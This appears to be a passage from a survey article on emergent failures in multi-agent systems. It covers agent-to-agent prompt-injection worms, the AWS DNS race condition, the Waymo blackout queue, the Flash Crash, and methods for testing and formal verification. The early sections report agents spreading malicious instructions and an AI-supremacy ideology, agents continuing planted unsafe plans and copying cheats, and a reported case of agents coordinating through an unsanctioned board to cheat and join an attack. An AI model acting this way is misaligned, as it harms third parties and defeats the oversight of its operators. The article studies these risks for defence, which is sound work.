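If each message reaches 20 agents, $R$ is 2, even though no agent has become easier to fool. The expected number of newly affected agents doubles each round until messages start reaching agents that are already affected. Testing one agent can estimate $p$ but not $k$, which depends on how the company has connected its agents. On a forum where everyone reads every post, $k$ is one less than the number of agents, so adding agents can by itself push the forum past the threshold.

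$R$ is an average that changes over time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied spread through shared files and memory. A few agents did most of the spreading, and $R$ fell below 1 as fewer unaffected agents remained.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes two projects from 2024: Morris II, which showed self-replicating prompts spreading through applications built on generative AI, and Prompt Infection, which showed malicious instructions passing directly between agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences.

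The most encouraging results come from Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*. They gave one of six coding agents an idea to spread, in wording they had refined over many rounds to make it contagious. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. More benign ideas, such as concern for the welfare of AI systems, spread more widely. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune. Ideas that had to pass through a long chain of agents often survived only in diluted form. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

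*AgentWorm* (2026) is far more pessimistic, projecting a ratio of spread to recovery between 21 and 32, where anything above 1 sustains an outbreak. The projection assumes a uniform network in which each agent has five contacts and operators clean up 5% of affected agents per round. By the same formula, cleaning up half of them each round would still leave the ratio at roughly 1.5 to 2.4. Operators facing an attack this contagious would therefore also have to reduce $k$ or $p$.

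A warning that protects agents against persuasion may not protect them when they inherit an unsafe task. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents resume work from a record that already contained an unsafe plan. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks with the planted record. Direct requests for the same harm succeeded less often. So an agent that would rarely invent a forbidden shortcut may continue one it finds half finished, much as Vaid's coding agents copied cheats. Wu and colleagues did not show unsafe behaviour spreading from one agent to the next, and a record that appears to be an agent's own earlier work may influence it more than a message from another agent.

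Reducing $k$ helps regardless of the model, but it requires knowing which channels exist. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data because a popular tool put them on the same network by default. Cutting off the receiving environment's network access stopped the transfer. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

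### Is this only bad access control?

One could object that ordinary security practice would have prevented most of these problems. ServiceNow's customers can change their settings. The mail agent in the staff-database test could have been limited to a list of approved addresses, and the finance agent did not need the power to pay anyone who asked. Confused-deputy problems also occurred in operating systems long before language models existed.

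Much of this is right, and a company should start with these measures. Permissions for individual agents can block all email to outside addresses or cap payments at £100, and these limits hold even when a model badly misjudges a message.

A permission that covers one agent's use of one resource cannot enforce rules that depend on where the data came from, who started the task or what other agents have done. For example, it cannot let the mail agent write to a garage but block messages that draw on a medical file. It also cannot limit the finance agent to payments the user asked for, or stop an agent from stating a total when another agent has already revealed a related one. The mail agent might make two requests to send the same words to the same address, one harmless and the other a leak, and a table of permissions has to allow both or block both.

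The sceptic is right that these are access-control problems. An owner could solve them by tightening every agent's permissions until no combination was dangerous, but in many systems the agents could then no longer do their jobs. Solving the problems while keeping those agents useful requires rules for the connected system as a whole.

Human approval can help, since a person may know why a message is going out. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an approval screen may show the first agent's plan but hide what later agents will do, and that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking.

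Security catalogues are beginning to cover vulnerabilities that arise from combinations of agents. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used guides to software security, has a catalogue for multi-agent systems. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies gaps in its coverage of threats such as a checking agent that inherits the power to act, or an attacker who splits a forbidden task among agents so that each part looks acceptable.

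Nguyen and colleagues compiled 193 threats in nine categories and scored 16 security frameworks against them. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, covering 65.3% of the threats. That figure is hard to interpret, because they also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. They drafted the threats with generative AI and had an expert review them. Some of the threats, such as hijacked keyboard shortcuts on an approval screen, would endanger a single agent just as much. A reviewer can draw questions from such a list, but still has to find out which of the company's agents receive text from which others, including through shared files and support tickets.

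## Failures that nobody anticipated

A catalogue of threats can list only what somebody has already thought of. After a serious incident, the people responsible for the system often say that nobody expected it. Sometimes they make the separate claim that nobody could have expected it.

A failure is unanticipated if the people responsible for the system had no requirement, test, alarm or plan that covered it when it happened. An investigator can usually establish this from their documents. A failure is unforeseeable if no analysis those people could reasonably have done, with the information they could get at the time, would have revealed it. Every unforeseeable failure is unanticipated, but some failures are unanticipated only because nobody did the analysis that would have revealed them.

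Both definitions depend on how one describes the failure. Nobody could have predicted that a fire at one substation would black out nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, although a power cut at some point was predictable. Neither description helps an engineer, who needs one specific enough to suggest a repair, such as "a power cut may make hundreds of driverless cars request help at the same time".

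*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, an article on software engineering, gives two reasons why engineers fail to predict what a system will do. With epistemic complexity, the connections between the parts are understandable in principle, but there are too many to trace. With inherent complexity, the connections change with the system's use and surroundings, so nobody can analyse them during development. The article treats any combination of large, independently owned systems as inherently complex and impossible to predict completely. That is probably true, but some of the failures in such a system may still be predictable.

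### Unstated requirements and overlooked interactions

Rushby asks how a system can fail after engineers have verified every component and checked the assembled design against requirements P, Q and R. It may break another requirement, S, that nobody thought to state, which he calls an unanticipated requirement. For example, an insurance company might check its claims agents for accuracy, average speed and cost. If the agents always handle simple claims first, people with complicated injuries may wait for months. The agents would still pass every check because nobody set a limit on the longest wait, although checking for one would have revealed the failure.

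What Rushby calls an unanticipated interaction can break a requirement that engineers did state and verify:

$$A \parallel B \vdash P, \qquad A \parallel C \vdash Q, \qquad A \parallel B \parallel C \nvdash P$$

Here ∥ means "running together with", and ⊢ means that the combination on the left guarantees the property on the right. A and B together guarantee P, and A and C together guarantee Q. But C, perhaps by breaking down, disturbs the way A and B work together, and P no longer holds. A and B are still behaving correctly, and so is C as far as Q is concerned. According to Rushby, this possibility is why America's aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines. The disturbance can also travel through the physical machine. In his example, Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks were not designed to interact, but debris from a burst tyre struck a tank.

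Rushby considers his diagnosis very similar to the one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book by the sociologist Charles Perrow about nuclear plants, aircraft and other hazardous technologies. Perrow was concerned with systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small and ordinary faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident. He called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they come from how the system is built.

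The theory is useful for comparing designs, but it is hard to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so people may call a system complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed. The theory's implications for agents are also mixed. Rushby suggests that components with more autonomy could reduce both complexity and coupling, since they can adjust to trouble locally, but he warns that intelligent components may then frustrate the goals of the whole system. He cites the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

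### Amazon's empty address record

On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the company's northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs act.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines. Amazon changes these addresses constantly as it adds machines and others break, so it automated the updates. A program called the DNS Planner monitored the machines that receive traffic and regularly produced a new plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans to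 the directory. They ran independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could carry on.

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. It then updated the service's endpoints, the names that programs look up, one at a time. When it had finished, it started a clean-up that deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.

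Shortly before midnight, one Enactor ran into unusual delays and had to retry several endpoints. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint and started its clean-up. Just then, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age at the start, but that check was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because it was many generations behind, which removed every address from the endpoint. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

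This fits Rushby's description of an unanticipated interaction. The directory lost its addresses because the delayed Enactor and the clean-up happened together. The delayed Enactor alone would have left an old list of addresses, which a later plan could have replaced, and the clean-up alone would have deleted only plans that nothing was using. Amazon ran three Enactors for reliability, and the race could not have happened with only one. Perrow had warned that safety devices can cause accidents by adding interactions of their own.

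Whether these programs count as agents depends on the definition. The Planner fits the broad definition fairly well, since it observes the machines' health and capacity and chooses a plan to keep traffic moving. The Enactors are borderline, because they look for plans and retry when blocked but have little choice about what to do. Neither would meet the narrower definition, which requires an agent to adapt its policy. The case is relevant either way, because the race came from several programs acting independently on one shared record, and programs with more freedom to choose can race in the same way.

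AWS had restored the directory by 2.25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began, but customers had problems until 2.20 that afternoon. A program that manages Amazon's physical servers needs a current lease, a kind of temporary registration, for each server before it can start new customer machines there. The leases had been expiring while DynamoDB was down. When the program tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. This was a metastable failure, and engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4.14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting parts of the program, and just over an hour later every server had a lease again.

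During the recovery, new machines started before their network settings had reached them, so they failed health checks and then passed them a little later. The checking program kept removing healthy equipment from service and putting it back. The extra load slowed the checks, which led other automation to remove more capacity until engineers switched that automation off at 9.36 a.m.

As a precaution against failure, Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system did not respond. The designers had not planned for the system to respond with invalid answers. It did so during the outage, and this locked legitimate customers out.

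Earlier outages had given some warning. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that also affected other Amazon services. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that a long outage in the same region, four years before this one, had also begun with DNS errors. These incidents showed how much depended on DynamoDB and the directory, but did not point to the Enactors. Programming textbooks contained a more specific warning, since they have long described the danger of checking a condition and acting on it later. Someone reviewing the design could have asked what would happen if an Enactor stalled between its check and its update. After the outage, Amazon also promised a new test of the server manager's recovery, which suggests that its earlier large-scale tests had not covered it.

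### Two agents, one record

Language-model agents are especially prone to race conditions because they take so long to write their output. Suppose two of the insurance company's agents open the same claim summary at 10.00. One adds a witness's statement and saves the summary at 10.01. The other adds the garage's estimate to the copy it opened at 10.00 and saves it slightly later, overwriting the first agent's version. The witness's statement is lost, and neither agent receives an error message. Engineers call this a lost update. Either agent would have produced a correct file if it had worked alone.

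The risk rises with the time between reading and writing. If other agents change a record at random moments, on average $\lambda$ times per second, and an agent takes $T$ seconds between reading and saving, the chance that somebody changes the record in the meantime is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

If changes come every ten minutes on average, an ordinary program that takes a hundredth of a second has about a one in 60,000 chance of a conflict, while an agent that takes a minute has a chance of nearly 10%. Replacing the program with a language-model agent could therefore turn a fault that might appear once in several years into a daily one.

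Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, catalogues five faults of this general type. In the main one, stale generation, agent $i$ reads a value, agent $j$ replaces it with a different one, and agent $i$ then saves work based on the old value. The timing is

$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{write}_i$$

For example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins preparing a flight booking. Before it finishes, the traveller changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent still books the flight for the 14th. Amazon's delayed Enactor similarly acted on a check that another Enactor had made obsolete.

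The catalogue also covers the "phantom tool", a tool removed after an agent plans to use it but before the agent calls it. In a causal cascade, one agent withdraws a result, but the work another agent has already based on it stays in place. In tool-effect reordering, the software carries out an agent's actions in the wrong order, perhaps confirming a payment before making it. In a split view, two copies of the shared memory differ, so agents that consult them at the same moment get different values.

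Khan wrote detectors for the first four faults and used a program verifier to prove that each detector flags exactly the records that meet a formal definition. The definition of causal cascades is deliberately broad, so that detector also flags some harmless cases. Khan also proved that two methods, locking and validation, prevent stale generation. Locking reserves a record for one agent while it works and makes other agents wait. Validation lets all the agents work freely, but the software refuses to save anything based on a value that has since changed, and the agent must redo the work. A looser version skips this check for agents that save nothing. In one of Khan's tests, it let through stale results in 3% of cases.

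In a pilot with 300 sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1% of sessions when agents planned and then executed a task, 35% when they triaged incoming work and 100% when they edited and reviewed a shared text. Khan designed the first task to produce a low rate and the last to produce a high one, so these figures do not estimate how common the fault is in practice. Validation used about 8% more tokens on one task and made no clear difference on the others. Locking raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

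A stale value does not always change an agent's decision. In Khan's tests, the share of decisions that would have been different with the current value ranged from none, for an agent whose work did not depend on the other agent's, to all, for an agent that assessed the other agent's work. An insurance company could therefore protect its assessing agent from stale values and leave some other agents unprotected.

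The flight booking is an invented example, and Khan found no record of stale generation in a production system. There is better evidence for lost updates, because Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from the Chinese company ByteDance, using the project's own test. Somebody had already reported the problem publicly, so deer-flow's users had a direct warning. Developers of other agent systems also had a more general warning, since Khan describes the phenomena as classical and database engineers have studied close relatives of them for decades.

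### Waymo's queue for human help

During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis competed for a limited number of remote assistants. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from an assistant before it goes, and waits at the junction until the answer comes.

In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Over the whole period its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The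 car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to collect it after the others.

SFCTA, the county's transport agency, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars, and some cars stopped more than once. It also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the typical crossing went well. However, SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, with one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes.

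Such a queue can form when requests arrive faster than people can answer them, and the wait then grows for as long as the surge lasts. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and an assistant spends one minute on each request. On average, about 13 assistants are busy. If a blackout makes every car ask once every ten minutes, the work needs 80 assistants. The Voice of San Francisco learned at a public hearing that Waymo has about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

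The cars affected one another both through their requests to the assistants and by blocking the road. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free the cars in a particular order. Before Waymo had explained the cause, he suspected that poor handling of excess requests could produce spiralling delays. The published figures do not show how much the blocked cars added to the queue. Even without that effect, the failure is emergent, because each car was delayed by the requests of the others. A single car at a dark junction would have received its answer promptly.

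Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) argues instead that broken traffic lights should be routine for a self-driving car. Both criticisms are reasonable, since more decisive cars would have sent the company fewer requests, and a better-prepared company would have answered more of them.

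The episode also involved an unstated requirement that the city's streets stay open. Stopping to wait for advice is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so can block the streets. Smith had argued for four years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car cannot continue.

Waymo had more specific warnings than Amazon. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, city officials had documented dozens of driverless cars that stopped and blocked traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for automated transport. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for plans that covered "overwhelmed remote assistants", almost exactly what happened. Waymo explained that it had introduced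 the confirmation requests early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company had not adjusted the procedure as its fleet grew.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash, the stock-market crash of 2010, involved programs from many competing firms. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* reports that in about ten minutes the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 600 points and roughly $800 billion of market value disappeared. Some shares that normally sold for tens of dollars traded at one cent, and others at more than $100,000. Prices recovered most of the loss within minutes. The head of the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, told Congress that the exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones.

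The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, published joint findings that September. They traced the trigger to a fund manager's decision to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that from 2.32 p.m. the fund manager's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers and built up a position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while the fund manager's program was still selling.

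A program that follows volume can respond to its own sales. Suppose trading unrelated to the program is $B$ contracts per minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands $m$ times within the next minute as fast traders pass it among themselves. If $V_t$ is the volume in minute $t$, then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t$$

With $m = 1$, volume settles about 10% above $B$. With $m = 8$, it settles at about 3.6 times $B$, and the program sells correspondingly faster. If $m$ is above 11, volume keeps growing. This simplification leaves out other traders who came and went that afternoon, but it illustrates why volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading could mean that there were many willing buyers, or that a few programs were trading the same contracts back and forth.

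People disputed the official account at once. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, pointed out that the fund manager's contracts made up 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% while the program was selling. It described the sale as a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. CME had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but the figures show that the sale alone cannot explain the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, agreed that there was no single culprit. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) emphasised bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon.

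Later research supported explanations based on interaction. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, although that pattern no longer worked. A study by Albert Menkveld, quoted by the brokerage Themis Trading, also concludes that the crash resulted from "agent interaction" and that no single participant caused it. The cause was still disputed almost six years after the crash, when WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* listed competing explanations, including ones that blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, high-frequency traders, typing errors and Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London.

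*Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* overstates how unpredictable the crash was when it describes the conditions behind it as "probably unforeseeable" and reports that no warning signs preceded it. Probably nobody could have predicted the minute of the crash or its depth, because each firm kept its programs secret and could change them without telling anyone. But Chilton described markets that were nervous all day and short of buyers before the sale began. Investigators had also blamed automatic selling programs for part of the much larger crash of October 1987. CME Group had already prepared for this general type of event, without knowing what would set it off, by putting in place automatic limits and pauses for sudden price movements. It reported that these worked as designed.

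### Hindsight and excuses

Anyone who lists warnings after a disaster already knows which ones mattered, so it is unfair to blame an engineer for missing one without considering how many others there were. Amazon must run many programs that check a condition once and act on it later, and nearly all of them cause no trouble. A reviewer in early October 2025 had no obvious reason to begin with the Enactors. Smith and Wansley warned about remote assistants, but they also warned about lost communications and mass dependence on driverless cars, neither of which has led to a comparable crisis.

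People responsible for a failure benefit from claiming that nobody could have known. A fair judgement depends on what they knew at the time and how difficult a precaution would have been. Amazon's fault was probably easy to repair, since an Enactor could have compared the plans again at the moment of writing, but finding it among so many programs could have taken a lot of work. The firms trading in 2010 could not have examined one another's programs, but the fund manager could have given its own program a price limit.

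Waymo has the weakest excuse for not anticipating its failure. The company knew how many cars and assistants it had, and it had seen how often cars sent requests for help in smaller outages, so it could have estimated the load in a large one. Outsiders could not have made this estimate. Even at the hearing the following March, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars, according to SFCTA.

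Perrow's theory predicts only that some accident will occur, and people can prepare to recover from one without knowing its cause, so the theory does not excuse a failure to prepare. Amazon could have written a recovery procedure for its server manager without foreseeing the race between its Enactors. Waymo could have kept its emergency line staffed without foreseeing a substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city called that line 31 times during the blackout and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

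It is also much harder to call a failure unanticipated after a similar one has happened. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a firework display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. The traffic alone may have trapped them, without any interaction between the cars. But the date of the fireworks was public, and Waymo already knew that many of its cars could get stuck at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that two weeks later the mayor asked the state for tighter rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

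Rushby mentions a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini that would make such disputes easier to settle. Engineers would record their ignorance as part of a system's requirements, rate it low, medium or high for each component, and work out how it accumulates as components combine. If the total became too high, they would consider replacing a poorly understood component with a simpler one. A dated record would also show an investigator which questions the engineers had left open before the failure and which they had never considered.

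## What testing before release can and cannot rule out

A tester could have found the race between Amazon's Enactors by stalling one of them at the right moment while the Planner kept producing plans. But no method can show before release that a system has no unwanted emergent behaviour of any kind. Engineers can still rule out many particular kinds, some of them completely.

### Too many combinations

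Suppose ten agents have ten possible states each, such as idle, waiting for an answer or writing to a file. Testing the agents one at a time means checking 100 states. Together, however, they can be in any of

$$10^{10} = 10{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

combinations. A program that checked a million combinations per second would finish in under three hours. With fifteen agents it would need about 32 years.

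This count includes many combinations that never occur. Szabo and Teo's ten birds had over 13 million possible combinations but passed through only 26 on average. But ten states is far too few for a language-model agent, because everything it has read can affect what it does next. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 Gradient Institute report that preceded their 2026 study, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn that agents may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction, which testing with single prompts would not reveal.

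Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to try. One established technique is to cover every combination of a few factors at a time. For the ten agents, 121 well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of states for every two agents. This works well if no failure depends on more than two agents. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 testing practices and pointed out that nobody has validated this assumption for agent systems. Amazon's outage depended on three components: a slow Enactor, a fast Enactor and a Planner that had moved many plans ahead.

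### Patterns too rare to see

Suppose a harmful pattern occurs once in 100,000 interactions. The chance that a test of 10,000 interactions misses it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

If a pattern occurs once in every 100,000 interactions, a service with a million interactions a day would produce it about ten times a day. Testers would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

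If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Running 10,000 tests without a failure is therefore compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is a poor guide to the real system. If the simulation produced no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate, $3/n$. With a safety factor of 5, the clean run of 10,000 interactions would support only the claim that fewer than 15 in 10,000 will fail.

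Agents that share a memory carry mistakes from one interaction into the next, so 10,000 test interactions may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Random variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation.

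Repeating ordinary runs is thus an inefficient way to find rare failures. Reid and colleagues recommend disturbing the system on purpose.

### Testers that learn to cause trouble

A program can search for the most damaging disturbances. Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, tried this on a team of two rescue robots that students had programmed for a university course. The robots had to dig survivors out of the rubble in a simulated city after an earthquake. Some rubble would move only if several robots dug in the same round, so the team could benefit from cooperating with robots outside it.

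Kidney and Denzinger added two tester robots, each of which followed a fixed list of 50 actions, one per round. A program started with seven plans, each containing a list for each tester, and ran them in the simulator. It then made new plans by splicing successful ones together or changing single actions, and discarded the worst. When searching for hostile testers, it mostly changed the actions just before the student team had scored a point. Each search lasted ten generations and took about five hours.

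The program looked separately for testers that raised the students' score and testers that lowered it. The scores count the survivors credited to the student team:

| World | Alone | With a second copy of the team | With helpful testers | With hostile testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
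| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

In the third designed world, the students' robots rescued eight survivors when working alone and six alongside a copy of themselves. Neither result suggests a serious fault, but with hostile testers present they rescued only one. The testers may have caused some of the loss simply by getting in the way. But Kidney and Denzinger examined the runs from the first and third designed worlds and found that, when a tester came near, the students' robots also ignored survivors they could have dug out without help. After a while the robots stopped doing anything, although they had enough time and energy to rescue more people.

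The program only searched for ways to lower a score. It had no instruction to look for robots that stop working, and people worked out the cause afterwards. The method can therefore expose faults that nobody has thought to describe, provided they affect something that is being measured.

A successful search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, since real robots may never make that exact sequence of moves. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety, because the program tries only a tiny share of the possible plans. Testing teams of language-model agents would take more computation, because their behaviour varies between runs and the program would have to run each plan several times.

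### Scenarios that nobody drew

Some harmful combinations are present in the design before anyone writes code. Designers often describe communicating programs with scenarios, diagrams showing which messages the programs send each other and in what order. In *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis give the example of a database that controls a nuclear plant's daily supply of uranium and nitric acid, which must be supplied in equal amounts to avoid an accident.

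One client program adds 1 to each of two amounts, and another doubles both. The designers draw two scenarios, one for each order in which the programs can run. If both amounts start at 1, they both end at 4 when the addition runs first and at 3 when the doubling runs first, so the two amounts are equal in either scenario.

However, each client sends separate messages to the uranium and acid records. The uranium record might receive the addition first while the acid record receives the doubling first, which leaves 4 units of uranium and 3 of acid. The messages that each client and each record sends or receives still match one of the approved scenarios. This third outcome is an implied scenario, meaning that any set of programs able to carry out the two approved scenarios can also produce it.

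Alur and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding implied scenarios in systems that must be free of deadlock. With $n$ components, $k$ scenarios and $r$ events in total, its running time grows in proportion to

$$k^2n + rn$$

The method uses what each component can observe locally, which avoids an explosion in the number of joint states. Without the condition on deadlock, the check takes a lot of computation.

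The original method handles a fixed set of finite scenarios. Uchitel, Kramer and Magee (2001) extended it to scenarios that can follow one another in branches and loops in *Detecting Implied Scenarios in MSCs Using LTSA*. They note that an implied scenario may be an acceptable case that the designers forgot to draw. Somebody has to decide which ones matter, but existing tools can produce many and offer no help after detecting them, according to *Characterization of Implied Scenarios as Families of Common Behavior*.

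Hendijani Fard and Far (2015), in *A New Approach for the Detection of Emergent Behaviors and Implied Scenarios*, observe that scenario diagrams show how different types of component interact but not how all the copies of one type interact with each other. A diagram with one buyer and one seller would not show what happens among a hundred sellers. The method also works best when agents send messages from a fixed list, so it suits messages like an insurance form with set fields much better than paragraphs of prose.

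### Proofs for any number of agents

Model checking can cover those hundred sellers if their rules are simple enough. A program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether a stated property holds. This is practical for a small, fixed number of agents, but the operator may later add more. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* describes how ten flying robots might hold a formation that breaks down when an eleventh joins.

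No procedure can determine for every possible system whether it will behave as intended with any number of agents, so researchers restrict the systems they consider. Some look for a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more produces no new behaviour. Checking systems up to the cutoff then covers all sizes. But *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) acknowledges that some systems may have no cutoff. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) notes that researchers must tune most cutoff methods to each class of system.

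In their work on swarms, Kouvaros and Lomuscio ask a narrower question about one property at a time. Let $S(n)$ be a swarm of $n$ identical robots and $\varphi$ the property. They look for a threshold $t$ such that

$$S(n) \models \varphi \quad \text{for every } n \ge t$$

where ⊨ means "has the property". Their procedure tracks a few robots individually. For all the others, it records which states at least one robot occupies, but not how many robots are in each. This compresses infinitely many possible swarms into one finite model.

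The procedure then calculates how many robots are enough to produce every relevant behaviour in that model. Swarms of that size or larger either all have the property or all lack it, so checking one swarm of that size is enough to know the result for every larger one. Engineers can check the smaller swarms one by one.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to robots that are supposed to gather on a five-by-five grid with edges that wrap around. A robot turns back if it loses contact with a neighbour that too few of its other neighbours can still detect. Otherwise, it makes a random right-angle turn if it has gained neighbours and goes straight ahead if it has not. They checked the property that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to all the others. The calculated threshold was 16 robots. The property failed at that size, so it also fails for every larger swarm, which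 no number of simulations could have established.

The example is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a finding about robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set the minimum number of neighbours in the first rule to zero, so under the rule as stated, no robot ever turns back. The result also covers a thousand robots on 25 squares, which is more than a real arena of that size could hold.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* implements a related method for swarms of any size. Agents that act at random are harder to verify. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* gives a procedure for them, but it cannot settle every case. Language-model agents are harder still, because they behave randomly and nobody can write down their rules in a short list.

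### The case for formal verification

Model checking is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a property. Unlike testing, it can rule out even extremely rare violations of that property, provided the proof is correct and the model matches the system.

A proof can also rule out failures whose causes nobody foresaw. Engineers need to state the outcome they want to avoid, but they don't have to list every way it could happen. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that their redesigned server manager would always recover, without anyone having to know beforehand that busy servers miss heartbeats.

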